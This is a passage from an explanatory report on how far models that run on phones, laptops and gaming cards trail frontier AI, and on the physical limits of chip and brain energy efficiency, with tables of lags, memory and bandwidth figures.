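| Price per token at a fixed score (Epoch AI) | 2023–2025 | 9- to 900-fold |
| Price of a whole benchmark at a fixed score, best-value models (Gundlach and colleagues) | 2024–2025 | 5- to 12-fold |
| The same for open-weight models, without the fall in chip costs | 2024–2025 | 3- to 4-fold |
| Training computing at the frontier (Ho and colleagues) | to 2025 | 6-fold |
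| Training computing to catch up to a known level | 2023–2025 | 16- to 57-fold |
| Training computing in small-scale tests (Patel and Han) | 2019–2025 | 1.9-fold |
| Parameters, general and reasoning benchmarks (*Densing Law of LLMs* and *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*) | 2023–2026 | 11- to 12-fold |
| Parameters, recall of facts (*Incompressible Knowledge Probes*) | 2023–2026 | 1.3-fold at most, perhaps none |
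| Accuracy per watt (Saad-Falcon and colleagues) | 2023–2025 | 2.3-fold |
| Accuracy per joule, as published (Saad-Falcon and colleagues) | 2023–2025 | 4.2-fold |
| Accuracy per joule, with chips dated by their release | 2019–2025 | about 2.4-fold |
| Energy of the median Gemini text prompt (Google) | 2024–2025 | 33-fold |

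## What small devices can run, and how far they trail the frontier

In mid-2025, the best models for a gaming computer were 6 to 12 months behind the frontier, and models small enough for a phone were only slightly further behind. These lags come from benchmarks that usually run on servers, so they don't reflect a phone's limited speed, cooling and battery. They also understate the gap for small models, which do worse on tests of broad knowledge.

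### Memory

At 4 bits each, 70 billion parameters take 35 GB of memory. Real files are a little larger because 4-bit formats keep some numbers at higher precision. Epoch AI's August 2025 study of gaming graphics cards used 0.54 bytes per parameter instead of 0.5, which makes the same model 38 GB.

The device also needs working memory for the context, which is all the text the model is taking into account, including its own answer so far. The model saves intermediate results for each token of context so that it doesn't have to recompute them for the next one. Engineers call this store the KV cache, and it grows in proportion to the length of the text:

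total memory = parameters × bits / 8 + context tokens × cache per token + software overhead

Nvidia's top gaming card, the RTX 5090, has 32 GB (29.8 GiB) of memory. Epoch AI assumes that 8,000 tokens of context take 6.6 GiB and the software another 2 GiB. That leaves 21.2 GiB for the model's parameters, enough for about 40 billion.

Longer contexts reduce that number. Some reasoning models write an average of 20,000 tokens per answer, and Epoch AI estimates that the cache then grows to 15 GiB. By the same arithmetic, the card would have room for only about 25 billion parameters.

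### Speed

Because the chip has to read every active parameter for each token, its speed for a single user has a limit:

maximum tokens per second = memory bandwidth / bytes read per token

A laptop with Apple's M4 Max chip can read 546 GB from memory each second. A dense model uses all its parameters for every token, so to run one with 70 billion parameters stored at 4 bits each, the laptop must read 35 GB per token. This limits it to about 16 tokens a second. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026) puts the real figures at about 40 GB per token and 8 to 12 tokens a second. People read roughly 5 tokens a second, so this is fast enough for a short answer but too slow for one that needs long reasoning.

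The mixture-of-experts model GPT-OSS-120B uses only 5.1 billion of its 117 billion parameters for each token. At 4 bits it reads about 2.6 GB per token, which limits it to 214 tokens a second on the same laptop. It actually runs at 40 to 60 tokens a second, around four or five times as fast as the dense model, although GPT-OSS-120B has 1.7 times as many parameters.

The dense model reaches 50% to 75% of its limit and the mixture-of-experts model only 20% to 30%. When the chip has little to read, other work such as arithmetic probably takes up most of the time. Both also slow down as the context grows. Beyond about 10,000 tokens, speed on these laptops falls by 30% to 50%. (Software can sometimes beat the formula by letting a small model guess several tokens ahead and having the large one check them all in one pass.)

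### Power, heat and batteries

Energy per token is the power draw divided by the number of tokens generated per second. A phone that draws 5 watts and generates 20 tokens a second uses 0.25 joules per token. A 500-token answer then takes 25 seconds and uses about 0.2% of a 15 Wh battery. If the model first generates 10,000 tokens of reasoning, the answer takes almost nine minutes and uses about 5%, so twenty such questions would nearly empty the battery.

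A phone can draw more than 5 watts only briefly, because it has no fan and the chip slows down when it gets hot. In earlier iPhones the memory sat on top of the processor and blocked some of the heat, according to TechSpot's *Apple says new A20 Pro chip can sustain twice the performance* (2026). The iPhone 18 Pro puts the two side by side and attaches the processor directly to a vapor chamber, a sealed metal container in which evaporating liquid carries heat away. Apple (2026) claims up to 40% more sustained performance than the previous model. TechSpot reports a claim of twice the sustained performance of the model two generations earlier, which is also about 40% a year.

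These are the manufacturer's figures, and Notebookcheck's *Apple A20 Pro debuts with 7-core GPU, 32-core Neural Engine* advises waiting for independent tests. Better cooling lets the phone run at a higher power for longer, which drains the battery sooner, but it doesn't reduce the energy used per token.

The energy a battery holds per litre has grown by 3.7% a year over the long run, a rate that doubles it in 19 years. Phone makers get extra capacity mostly by finding more space for the battery. Some versions of the iPhone 18 Pro have no SIM card slot, and Apple uses the space for a larger battery, which raises video playback from 34 hours to 36. That 6% gain is as much as energy per litre improves in a year and a half.

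Battery life for video is a poor guide to battery life for AI, because phones have special circuits that play video using little power. If a phone's battery holds 15 Wh, 36 hours of video uses an average of 0.4 watts. A model running constantly at 5 watts would drain the same battery in three hours. Top-end laptops can't gain much from bigger batteries, because theirs are already close to 100 Wh, the most that airlines usually let passengers carry without special permission.

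### The devices of 2026

The table compares four kinds of device. Apple said only that the iPhone's memory bandwidth is 50% higher than before. Leaks described by Notebookcheck point to a 96-bit connection to memory, up from 64. If each line carries an assumed 9.6 billion bits a second, the bandwidth is 115 GB a second. The iPhone's 12 GB of memory comes from an analyst's note reported in iClarified's *iPhone 18 Pro, Pro Max, and Fold to Feature A20 Pro* (2026). The power and battery columns and the row for the ordinary laptop are typical round numbers.

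| Device | Memory | Bandwidth | Sustained power | Battery | Largest dense model at 4 bits | Maximum speed of an 8-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone (iPhone 18 Pro) | 12 GB | 115 GB/s | 5 W | 15 Wh | 13 billion | 27 tokens/s |
| Ordinary laptop | 16 GB | 120 GB/s | 20 W | 55 Wh | 15 billion | 28 tokens/s |
| Top-end laptop (MacBook Pro, M5 Max) | 128 GB | 614 GB/s | 60 W | 100 Wh | 200 billion | 140 tokens/s |
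| Gaming computer (RTX 5090) | 32 GB on the card | 1,792 GB/s | 575 W | none | 40 billion | 415 tokens/s |

The model sizes assume that the operating system and other apps use 4 GB on the phone, 6 GB on the ordinary laptop and 8 GB on the top-end one, and that context and software use another 1, 2 and 10 GB respectively. A phone with 8 GB of memory would have room for only about 5 or 6 billion parameters.

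The gaming card reads its memory three times as fast as the top-end laptop, but the largest model it can hold is only a fifth the size. The top-end laptop can hold a very large model, but it would produce at most 6 tokens a second with a dense one of 200 billion parameters. An ordinary laptop is hardly better than the phone in memory speed or capacity, though it can run for longer without overheating.

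More memory would help phones and ordinary laptops most, but by 2026 memory prices had risen sharply as manufacturers shifted production to AI data centres. If memory went from $3 to $6 per gigabyte (assumed prices), doubling a phone's 12 GB would cost its maker $72 instead of $36. Apple launched only its expensive phones in September 2026, starting at $1,199. TidBITS's *iPhone 18 Pro Gets A20 Pro and Variable Aperture Camera* suggests that holding back the plain iPhone 18 may have helped Apple manage limited component supplies.

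Memory already limits which phones can run the best on-device models. Apple's most capable on-device model needs 12 GB, which rules out the standard iPhone 17, according to MacRumors' *Apple's Most Powerful On-Device AI Now Requires iPhone 17 Pro* (2026). The MacBook Pro's maximum memory has stayed at 128 GB since late 2023.

### Fitting more capability into the same memory

Developers have three main ways around the memory limit, and each gives something up.

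Quantization reduces accuracy somewhat. DeepSeek V4 Flash, an open-weight model with 284 billion parameters, would need at least 142 GB at 4 bits, too much for any laptop. A version by the programmer antirez takes 80.8 GB, or 2.3 bits per parameter on average, by storing most of the experts' parameters at about 2 bits and the more sensitive parts at 8. According to *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop*, ordinary 4-bit versions of dense models lose 1 to 3 points on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of hard benchmarks. This mixed version loses slightly more.

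A mixture-of-experts model spends less time reading weights than a dense model of the same size, but it needs just as much memory to hold them. Two open-weight models from Alibaba's Qwen3.6 family, one dense and one a mixture of experts, illustrate the trade-off.

| Model | Index score | Memory at 4 bits | Read per token | Maximum speed at 546 GB/s | At 120 GB/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6 27B (dense) | 46 | 15 GB | 15 GB | 36 tokens/s | 8 tokens/s |
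| Qwen3.6 35B A3B (3 billion active) | 43 | 19 GB | 1.6 GB | 340 tokens/s | 75 tokens/s |

The dense model scores higher and needs less memory, but with an ordinary laptop's memory bandwidth it would take at least 20 minutes to generate 10,000 tokens. The mixture of experts could in theory generate them in just over two minutes. Either model would leave a 16 GB laptop almost no memory for context and the operating system.

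Saad-Falcon and Narayan argue in *From Minions to OpenJarvis* that the mixture-of-experts design suits data centres better than personal devices. A data centre answers many users at once, so most experts are in use at any moment, whereas on a laptop with one user, most of them take up memory while idle. Saad-Falcon and Narayan therefore expect future models for personal devices to be small and dense. That makes sense where memory is scarce, as it is on phones and ordinary laptops, which are also short of bandwidth. But they describe personal devices as having plenty of memory and too little bandwidth, using a workstation with 128 GB as their example, and a mixture of experts helps in that case.

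Apple's AFM 3 Core Advanced runs without keeping the whole model in working memory. It has 20 billion parameters, of which 1 to 4 billion are active at a time. According to MacStories' *The Third Generation of Apple's Foundation Models and AFM Core Advanced*, the phone keeps the model in flash memory, the slower storage that holds photos and apps, and chooses the active parameters once per prompt.

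Apple's model has to choose its experts only once per answer because loading them from flash memory is slow. As a rough calculation, four billion parameters at 4 bits take 2 GB, which would load in half a second at an assumed flash speed of 4 GB a second. A typical mixture of experts can pick different experts for every token, so in the worst case it would spend half a second loading before each one and write two tokens a second. *Large-Model AI for Apple Devices* calls Apple's design a notable accomplishment for making flash storage practical. The likely drawback is that the model can't switch experts if the answer moves on to a different subject.

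Distillation makes a model more capable without changing the memory it needs. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek used the outputs of its large reasoning model R1 to retrain Qwen2.5 32B, an existing open-weight model. In Epoch AI's data, the model's score rose from 47% to 62% on GPQA Diamond, the graduate-level science questions, but only from 70% to 74% on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam covering subjects from law to physics.

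The small model appears to have learned how to reason through problems more than it learned new facts. It also learned to write out long chains of reasoning, which use more time and battery. Distillation requires a stronger model for the small one to learn from, so it helps small models follow the frontier, not overtake it.

### Two years of models on the same laptop

*Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* tracked the smartest open-weight model that could run on the most expensive MacBook Pro at various dates. To count, a model had to fit in 128 GB and produce at least 5 tokens a second.

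| Date | Best model chosen | Index score |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Llama 3 70B | 10 |
| October 2024 | Qwen 2.5 72B | 16 |
| March 2025 | Llama 3.3 70B | 14 |
| October 2025 | GPT-OSS-120B | 33 |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 47 |

Memory stayed the same and bandwidth rose by about half, so nearly all the improvement came from the models. The post divides 47 by 10 and concludes that intelligence on a laptop doubles every 10.7 months, more than twice as fast as Moore's law.

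That conclusion relies on a ratio of index scores, which depends on the choice of tests. A score of zero means only that a model failed the current tests, not that it has no ability. If Artificial Analysis added easy questions that gave every model 10 more points, the same models would go from 20 to 57, a 2.9-fold gain instead of a 4.7-fold one. The company revised the index twice during those two years. The post converts all its scores to the latest version, but yaroslavvb (2026) notes in *How far behind is open-source AI?* that older models do so badly on today's tests that even their order is unreliable. If Llama 3 had scored 13 instead of 10, the gain would have been 3.6-fold.

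The score also can't keep doubling on a scale that ends at 100. At the post's rate of one doubling every 10.7 months, it would reach 102 after another 12 months. The post instead predicts about 75 for May 2027, which would mean a doubling time of 18 months.

The same kind of progress looks much smaller on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. Epoch AI finds that the frontier's ECI score has risen linearly since September 2024, by 14 points a year. OpenAI's o1 scored about 143 in December 2024, and its GPT-5.5 scored 158 in April 2026. Calling GPT-5.5 11% more intelligent than o1 would be as meaningless as calling it 4.7 times as intelligent.

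The list's March 2025 entry scores lower than its October 2024 entry, although the older model still ran on the same laptop. The list also leaves out QwQ-32B, a dense reasoning model that Alibaba released in March 2025. In Epoch AI's data, QwQ-32B scored 48 on an earlier version of the index, against 26 for Qwen2.5 32B, released six months before. The post attributes the 2025 jump to the arrival of mixture-of-experts models, but some of it came earlier, from reasoning models.

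The comparison is still useful as a record of what one machine can do. The best choice for the laptop in May 2026 may have been the smaller Qwen3.6 27B. It scores 46, one point below DeepSeek V4 Flash, and that gap is probably smaller than the difference in how much quantization lowers each model's score. It also needs only 15 GB, so it can run on a gaming card. Months are a better measure than multiples of how far such models trail the frontier.

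### Measured lags

In an August 2025 study, Epoch AI fitted one trend line to the best open-weight models that can run on a single top gaming graphics card and another to the best models of any kind, then measured the average gap between the lines in months. The lag was 6.3 months on the Artificial Analysis index, 7.3 on MMLU-Pro, 7.4 on GPQA Diamond and 12.4 on LM Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. On LM Arena, the small models' scores were rising by 125 points a year, against 80 for the frontier, so that lag was shrinking.

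A newer model suggests that the lag has not changed much. In February 2026 Alibaba released Qwen 3.5 Flash, a hosted version of a mixture of experts with 35 billion parameters, which at 4 bits would fit on the same card. It scored 144.9 on the ECI in data Epoch AI published in May. The first frontier model clearly above that level was OpenAI's o3, which scored 147.3 and came out in April 2025, so the lag was about ten months. The score is uncertain by several points, and at 14 points a year, an error of four points would change the estimated lag by more than three months.

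Open-weight models of any size are closer to the frontier than those that fit on small devices. From January to May 2026, the best of them were on average four months behind on the ECI. Epoch AI counted an open model as caught up when its score was statistically indistinguishable from the older closed model's. The lag was six months when Epoch AI required a strictly higher score. The average gap of 8 points also suggests a longer lag, because the frontier takes about seven months to rise that much.

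*How far behind are open models* used a different method, comparing when the first closed model and the first open model passed each score threshold on 17 benchmarks. The thresholds were usually 5 percentage points apart. Open models were 4 to 6 months behind on benchmarks with public questions and 8 to 10 months behind on those with private questions, which developers can't train on. The gap was smallest in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and has grown since.

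The figure from private benchmarks could be too high. Testers who want to protect their questions often run open models through outside hosting companies, whose versions sometimes perform slightly worse. OpenAI also had access to part of one private benchmark, which may have helped closed models reach its thresholds early. Still, the two groups of benchmarks show the same trend over time despite sharing no tests.

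The gap between open-weight and closed models has been studied most closely in cybersecurity, because defenders want to know how long they have before anyone can download a dangerous capability. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, tested models on 70 short hacking tasks and on attacks against simulated company networks. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched closed models from four months earlier on the short tasks and one from almost seven months earlier on the simulated networks. For most of 2025, the lag had been 6 to 10 months.

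In October 2026, Epoch AI's cyber index put Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the frontier. Epoch had earlier found a lag of about seven months on a visual reasoning test in which models answer questions about photos of half-assembled IKEA furniture.

| Models compared with the frontier | Measured on | Date | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open models on one gaming card | four measures (Epoch AI) | August 2025 | 6 to 12 |
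| One model with 35 billion parameters | ECI | February 2026 | about 10 |
| Open models of any size | ECI (Epoch AI) | January to May 2026 | 4 to 6 |
| Open models of any size | public benchmarks (*How far behind are open models*) | 2026 | 4 to 6 |
| Open models of any size | private benchmarks (*How far behind are open models*) | 2026 | 8 to 10 |
| GLM-5.2 | hacking tasks (AISI) | July 2026 | 4 to 7 |
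| Open models of any size | furniture assembly (Epoch AI) | September 2026 | about 7 |
| GLM-5.3 | cyber index (Epoch AI) | October 2026 | 6 to 7 |

All these lags measure the age of the closed models that open models have now matched, so they don't show how long it will take to match today's best. AISI warns that its result doesn't predict whether open models will repeat the large jumps that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026. Also in 2026, CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the strongest open-weight model for hacking at its release, but still significantly weaker than the best closed US models.

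The rows for open models of any size also give lower limits on how far personal devices trail the frontier, because some of these models are too large to run on them. GLM-5.2, for example, has 744 billion parameters and needs about 400 GB at 4 bits, three times the memory of the top-end laptop.

### Phones

Epoch AI's 2025 data include models small enough for a phone or an ordinary laptop, but the study didn't calculate a lag for them. The next table shows the lag in months for one strong model of each size, measured from the first frontier model in the data that scored at least as high.

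| Size of model | Model and date | GPQA Diamond | MMLU-Pro | Artificial Analysis index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone (8 billion) | DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, May 2025 | 8.5 | 12.5 | 8.5 |
| Ordinary laptop (15 billion) | Qwen3 14B, April 2025 | 7.5 | 6 | 5 |
| Gaming card (32 billion) | EXAONE 4.0 32B, July 2025 | 7 | 7 | 7 |

The phone-sized model has the longest lag on all three measures, but only by a few months on two of them. The method slightly understates the lags, because a small model's score often falls between those of two frontier models and the table measures the lag from the later one. With only one model of each size, a difference of a month or two means little.

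These models would fit on the devices, but their scores were measured on other hardware. All three are reasoning models that write long answers. On the hacking tasks, AISI let models use up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. A phone writing 20 tokens a second would need about 35 hours and twelve full batteries to write that many. Much of the total is text the model reads, which goes faster, but a phone still couldn't finish on one charge. On long tasks, speed and battery life limit phones more than benchmark scores suggest.

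*The Desktop Frontier* (Osman, 2026) says that an iPhone can now run a model of GPT-4o's quality, but it doesn't name the model or a test. Epoch AI's data make the claim plausible on benchmarks. The 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model equalled GPT-4o's May 2024 score on MMLU-Pro and beat it by 12 points on GPQA Diamond. But the DeepSeek model had the advantage of reasoning at length, while GPT-4o answered immediately.

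Larger models may soon fit on phones. MacRumors' *Apple Exploring Ways to Run Much Larger AI Models Directly on iPhones* (2026) reports that the company PrismML has built an on-device version of Qwen 3.6 in which all 27 billion parameters are active at once. To fit in the roughly 7 GB that a 12 GB phone can spare, each parameter could take only about 2 bits. At that size the phone could generate at most 17 tokens a second. The index score of 46 is for the full-precision version. If the compressed version kept most of that score, phones would nearly catch up with gaming cards.

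Apple's products still divide AI work between phone and server. Most supported iPhones run an on-device model with about 3 billion parameters, and the newest run one with 20 billion. Siri AI, the assistant Apple introduced in September 2026, also uses models on Apple's servers, and Apple sets daily limits on that use.

### Benchmark tuning and missing facts

Epoch AI's data give some support to its warning that developers tune small models to particular benchmarks. Three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, two from Tencent and one from Xiaomi, scored 60% to 61% on GPQA Diamond in mid-2025. Frontier models with that score got 74% to 77% on MMLU-Pro, but the three small models got only 52% to 59%. Tencent's 4-billion-parameter model was 11 months behind the frontier on GPQA Diamond and at least 17 months behind on MMLU-Pro.

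Tuning is one explanation. The other is that MMLU-Pro covers more subjects, so doing well on it takes more factual knowledge. If tuning is the cause, the GPQA score overstates how well these models reason, and the true lag is longer on every task. If missing facts are the cause, the lag depends on how much knowledge a task requires.

Other comparisons partly support the second explanation. Osman reports that the dense Qwen3.6 27B beats Alibaba's earlier mixture of experts with 397 billion parameters. The written version of the talk adds that the larger model still scores higher on several tests of knowledge and reasoning, while the smaller one leads on some coding tests. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* fits a rule that links recall of facts to the number of parameters. Under that rule, DeepSeek V4 Flash, which has about ten times as many parameters as Qwen3.6 27B, would recall about 15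 percentage points more facts, although their index scores differ by one point.

The size of the tuning effect on small models is uncertain. For open models in general, the lag was almost twice as long on private benchmarks as on public ones. If the same were true of models that run on gaming cards, their lag of 6 to 12 months would become about one to two years.

How far small devices trail the frontier depends more on the type of task than any average suggests. Saad-Falcon and Narayan found that for 88.7% of single chat and reasoning questions, at least one of the 20 or so small models they tested could answer correctly. The best single model managed 71.3%, so a user would need a way to pick the right model for each question to reach the higher figure. They consider chat and simple lookups nearly solved on personal devices. Cloud models are still better at coding and operating a web browser.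 Someone who mostly asks short questions on a phone may therefore notice no lag, but a phone can't yet run a model that programs alone for hours.

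## Physical and informational limits on further gains

AI chips have much more room to improve in energy efficiency than lamps or heat engines, and could probably become close to a hundred times more efficient without any new kind of chip. Small devices will reach other limits sooner, because reading a model's parameters from memory takes energy and each parameter can hold only a few bits of knowledge.

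### Landauer's limit

Erasing information always produces heat, and in 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer worked out the minimum. Suppose a memory cell holds either 0 or 1 with equal probability, and a circuit resets it to 0. The cell had two possible states before the reset and has one afterwards. Entropy is k times the natural logarithm of the number of equally likely states, where k is Boltzmann's constant, so the cell's entropy falls by k ln 2. By the second law of thermodynamics total entropy can't fall, so the surroundings must gain at least that much. Heat Q released at temperature T raises their entropy by Q/T, which gives

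Q ≥ kT ln 2

At 300 K this is 2.9 × 10^-21 joules per erased bit. (Shannon's formula gives the same expression for the least energy a radio receiver needs per bit.)

A chip that multiplies two 16-bit numbers and keeps only a 16-bit result erases about 16 bits, so it must release at least 4.6 × 10^-20 joules of heat. Nvidia's H100 does about 10^15 such operations a second on 700 watts, which is 7 × 10^-13 joules each, or about 15 million times the minimum.

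### Why real chips use millions of times more

*Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) gives the figures needed to break this factor down. CMOS is the standard type of transistor circuit in today's chips. The H100 has 80 billion transistors and runs at 1.83 billion cycles a second. If a tenth of the transistors switch in each cycle, which is typical, each switch uses about 4.8 × 10^-17 joules, or 17,000 times Landauer's limit. Each 16-bit operation takes about 15,000 switches, over 900 times the number of bits it erases. Multiplying 17,000 by 900 gives the factor of 15 million.

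Part of the energy per switch is needed for reliability. The random thermal motion of electrons can flip a bit. If an energy barrier E protects the bit, the chance of a flip is roughly e^(−E/kT). With a barrier of kT ln 2, that chance is one half, so the bit is useless. The H100 makes about 1.5 × 10^19 switches a second. To hold errors to one every three months, it would need a barrier of about 60 kT, or 87 times Landauer's limit. An ordinary circuit turns all of that energy into heat every time it switches.

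Most of the remaining energy goes into wires. Each switch has to charge the wire that carries its result onwards, and the energy follows the same C × V² rule as for a transistor's gate. Ho and colleagues calculate that if wires accounted for all the H100's power, each switch would charge about 240 nanometres of wire, which is plausible given the spacing between transistors. The capacitance of a given length of wire hardly changed between 2007 and 2022, because making wires thinner raises their resistance and slows the signal. Lowering the voltage would save energy, but transistors, which now run at about 0.7 volts, become slow and leaky well above the theoretical minimum of 0.036 volts.

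The 15,000 switches per operation come mostly from circuits other than the multiplier. A bare 16-bit multiplier needs about 4,800 transistors, of which perhaps 480 would switch. The other circuits fetch data, control the computation and handle other number formats.

*Designing the Optimal Bit* (2017) notes that a device gets close to the minimum energy only if it changes state very slowly. Wimsatt, Boyd and colleagues (2020) also found that in circuits whose control signals look the same forwards and backwards in time, the energy needed to erase a bit grows without limit as the error rate approaches zero.

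A phone running a language model uses the most energy reading from memory outside the processor. Ho and colleagues estimate that reading one bit from separate memory chips takes about 5 trillionths of a joule. A model with 8 billion parameters at 4 bits each has to read 32 billion bits for every token, which takes 0.16 joules. That may be almost two-thirds of the 0.25 joules per token that a phone uses at 5 watts and 20 tokens a second. The estimate is for computers in general, and phone memory may use somewhat less, but even if arithmetic took no energy, the phone's energy use would fall by well under half.

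### How far ordinary chips can still go

To estimate the maximum efficiency, Ho and colleagues gave each quantity a range of values that engineers might eventually reach. For example, a 4-bit operation would take 30 to 3,000 switches and run at 0.1 to 0.6 volts. They drew combinations at random and calculated the efficiency of each. The central estimate was 4.7 × 10^15 4-bit operations per joule, which they convert to a 207-fold improvement on the H100. One standard deviation is a factor of five, so the plausible range is about 40-fold to 1,000-fold.

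Chips have already used some of this room for improvement. At a fixed 16 bits, a site full of Nvidia's Rubin chips does about 2.4 times as much work per joule as one built mainly on H100s, which leaves a possible further gain of roughly 85-fold. That gain may come slowly. In the industry's 2022 roadmap, the spacing between transistor gates shrinks only from 48 to 38 nanometres by 2037, the voltage falls to about 0.6 volts, and wire capacitance per unit length stays the same. If wires shorten in step with the gates, charging one will take 1.7 times less energy after 15 years, an improvement of less than 4% a year. Faster progress would have to come from designs that need fewer switches per operation.

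Koomey has cited a much larger figure, the physicist Richard Feynman's 1985 estimate that efficiency could improve 100 billion-fold (10^11), not counting new technologies such as quantum computing, according to MIT Technology Review's *A New and Improved Moore's Law* (2011). Koomey compared this with the 40,000-fold gain since 1985 and concluded that engineers had barely begun. Feynman's estimate assumed a transistor made of three atoms, and Koomey's trend would reach that efficiency in 2041, according to GfxSpeak's *Koomey’s Law rewrites the future of computing*.

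That date assumes a doubling every year and a half. If the gain up to 2009 was closer to 8,000-fold, as the slower trend after 2000 implies, and efficiency keeps doubling every 2.6 years, the date moves to about 2070. On the same trend, Feynman's figure would allow an almost 400,000-fold gain after the H100, about 2,000 times the gain that Ho and colleagues allow. Their estimate includes the wires and control circuits, while Feynman's figure covers only the switching of a three-atom transistor.

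Neither figure is a fundamental physical limit. Feynman's *Quantum Mechanical Computers* (1985) found no fundamental limit on computers apart from the size of atoms. Landauer's limit applies only to erased bits, and a reversible computer would avoid erasing them by keeping enough information to run each step backwards. *Approaching the Physical Limits of Computing* (Frank, 2005) argues that such circuits could recover and reuse nearly all the energy in their signals. But in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert January 23 2020*, Wolpert, who studies the thermodynamics of computation, reports that most physicists in the field regard the idea as a non-starter. Ho and colleagues' estimate excludes reversible circuits, optical and analog chips, and chips that do arithmetic inside the memory. The last of these would save much of the energy a phone spends on reading parameters.

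### Forethought's estimate

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, estimates limits for software as well as chips in *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), which it describes as a rough research note. It estimates that chips can improve by about 2 orders of magnitude within the current paradigm and about 6 in total near Landauer's limit, and that software can improve by about 12.

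The figure of 2 comes from Ho and colleagues, so it doesn't independently support their estimate. For the figure of 6, Forethought assumes that an 8-bit operation erases about 10 bits. Landauer's limit then allows 3 × 10^19 operations per joule, against about 10^13 today, a gap of 6.5 orders of magnitude. This assumes that wires lose no energy and that erasing a bit takes the minimum possible energy. If a reliable bit takes 60 kT, the gap shrinks by two orders of magnitude.

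Forethought bases its estimate of the remaining software gains on a comparison with the human brain. It puts the computation in a human lifetime of learning at 10^24 operations and projected that GPT-6 would take 10^29 to train. If each of the model's operations were as useful as one of the brain's, the model would be 5 orders of magnitude less efficient as a learner. Forethought adds another 4 to 10 orders of magnitude because learning could be more efficient than the brain's, given that people spend little of their lives in focused study and evolution searched blindly for the brain's design. The estimated software gains therefore total 9 to 15 orders of magnitude, with a midpoint of 12.

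This last addition is the weakest step, because it supplies more than half of the total and nobody has measured a learner more efficient than a brain. The 5 is also doubtful because it depends on a projection. Ostrovsky's estimate for a recent leading model is around 10^26 operations, which would leave a gap of 2 orders of magnitude and lower the midpoint to 9.

The 12 orders of magnitude also apply to training. By the rule that the compute needed to run a model grows with the square root of the compute needed to train it, the 12 orders would become 6 for a phone that only runs the model. That is still a factor of a million, and a model with a millionth of GPT-4's 1.8 trillion parameters would have 1.8 million, too few to hold much knowledge however well it reasoned.

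### What the brain shows

The human brain runs on roughly 20 watts, so human-level thought is possible at that power, given the right hardware. An ordinary laptop can sustain 20 watts, but a phone can sustain only about a quarter of that, and 20 watts would drain a 15 Wh phone battery in 45 minutes. Whether human-level thought can run on much less power is disputed.

In *Brain Efficiency*, Jacob Cannell argues that the brain is already close to the practical limit of energy efficiency. Cannell estimates that each reliable bit takes about 1 electronvolt (40 kT). Moving a bit along a wire takes a similar amount of energy for every nanometre or so, as if the bit were copied from one tile to the next. At 100 millivolts, this is about 10 femtojoules (10 × 10^-15 joules) per bit per millimetre. Synapses, the junctions where neurons connect, act as analog multipliers. By Cannell's estimates, the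 synapses and the brain's wiring each need as much as a watt, which is within about a factor of ten of what the brain uses. Graphics processors also use only 10 to 100 times their minimum energy by these estimates, so a computer that matched the brain's efficiency would have used up most of the remaining room for improvement.

*The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* disputes each of these steps. A circuit could in principle recover most of the energy that holds a bit in place, and would have to lose only kT ln 2 when it erased the bit. Moving a bit doesn't have to use any energy, since a hard drive drifting through space carries its data without using any. The laws of physics also don't require multiplication to be analog. The minimum energy for a digital 8-bit multiplication is less than 0.32 electronvolts, compared with about 6,000 in Cannell's calculation. Cannell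 replied that the claim was only about conventional, irreversible computers, and agreed that the wording should have made this clearer.

A prize contest on the question drew over a hundred technical comments. One entry calculated that 100 metres of thick coaxial cable could carry 160 billion bits a second while losing 0.9 watts as heat, or about 0.06 femtojoules per bit per millimetre, far below Cannell's supposed minimum. Steven Byrnes objected to the tile model itself, because the voltage in a short wire rises everywhere at almost the same time and nothing is copied along it. The organiser, who had been sympathetic to Cannell, reports in *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* that the tile model is probably invalid.

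The cable shows that the limit is not a law of physics, but there could still be a practical limit, because thick coaxial cable cannot fit between transistors. The same contestant attributed the high energy of on-chip wires to engineering constraints. The two sides differ little on chips. Cannell's estimate of 10- to 100-fold overlaps the lower half of the range that Ho and colleagues give, and Erdil, who worked on that range, was one of the critics who won a prize.

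Physicists also disagree about how close the brain comes to Landauer's limit. In Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel Spring 2020* (2020), Riedel thinks it very unlikely that the brain computes anywhere near the limit, and gives the example of cells that use billions of molecules to communicate about 5 bits. Wolpert, by contrast, presumes that evolution has highly optimised the energy efficiency of an organ that uses so much energy.

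Much of this matters little in a data centre. A critic in *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency* points out that electricity for a human-level AI would be affordable even if it drew 1,000 times the brain's power. At 10 cents per kWh, 20 kilowatts costs $2 an hour. A phone cannot draw that much power. If Cannell is right, a phone built from conventional chips could run a human-level mind only slowly or in short bursts. His critics think physics allows more, but they have not described a chip that would achieve it.

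Phones may fall further short of brains in memory than in arithmetic. Forethought's 10^24 operations, spread over 30 years, come to about 10^15 per second, or 5 × 10^13 per joule at the brain's 20 watts. A site full of Rubin chips does 7 × 10^12 8-bit operations per joule, about a seventh as many. But Cannell estimates that a single 2021 graphics processor, though fast enough to run a brain-sized network at the brain's speed, had less than a thousandth of the memory needed to hold it. Today's phones have even less memory. Cannell expects efficient hardware to end up like the brain, which stores its connections where it computes with them.

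### How many facts fit in a parameter

A model can't deduce the founding year of an obscure museum, however well it reasons. If the year could be any of about 500, storing it takes about 9 bits, and better training can't reduce that.

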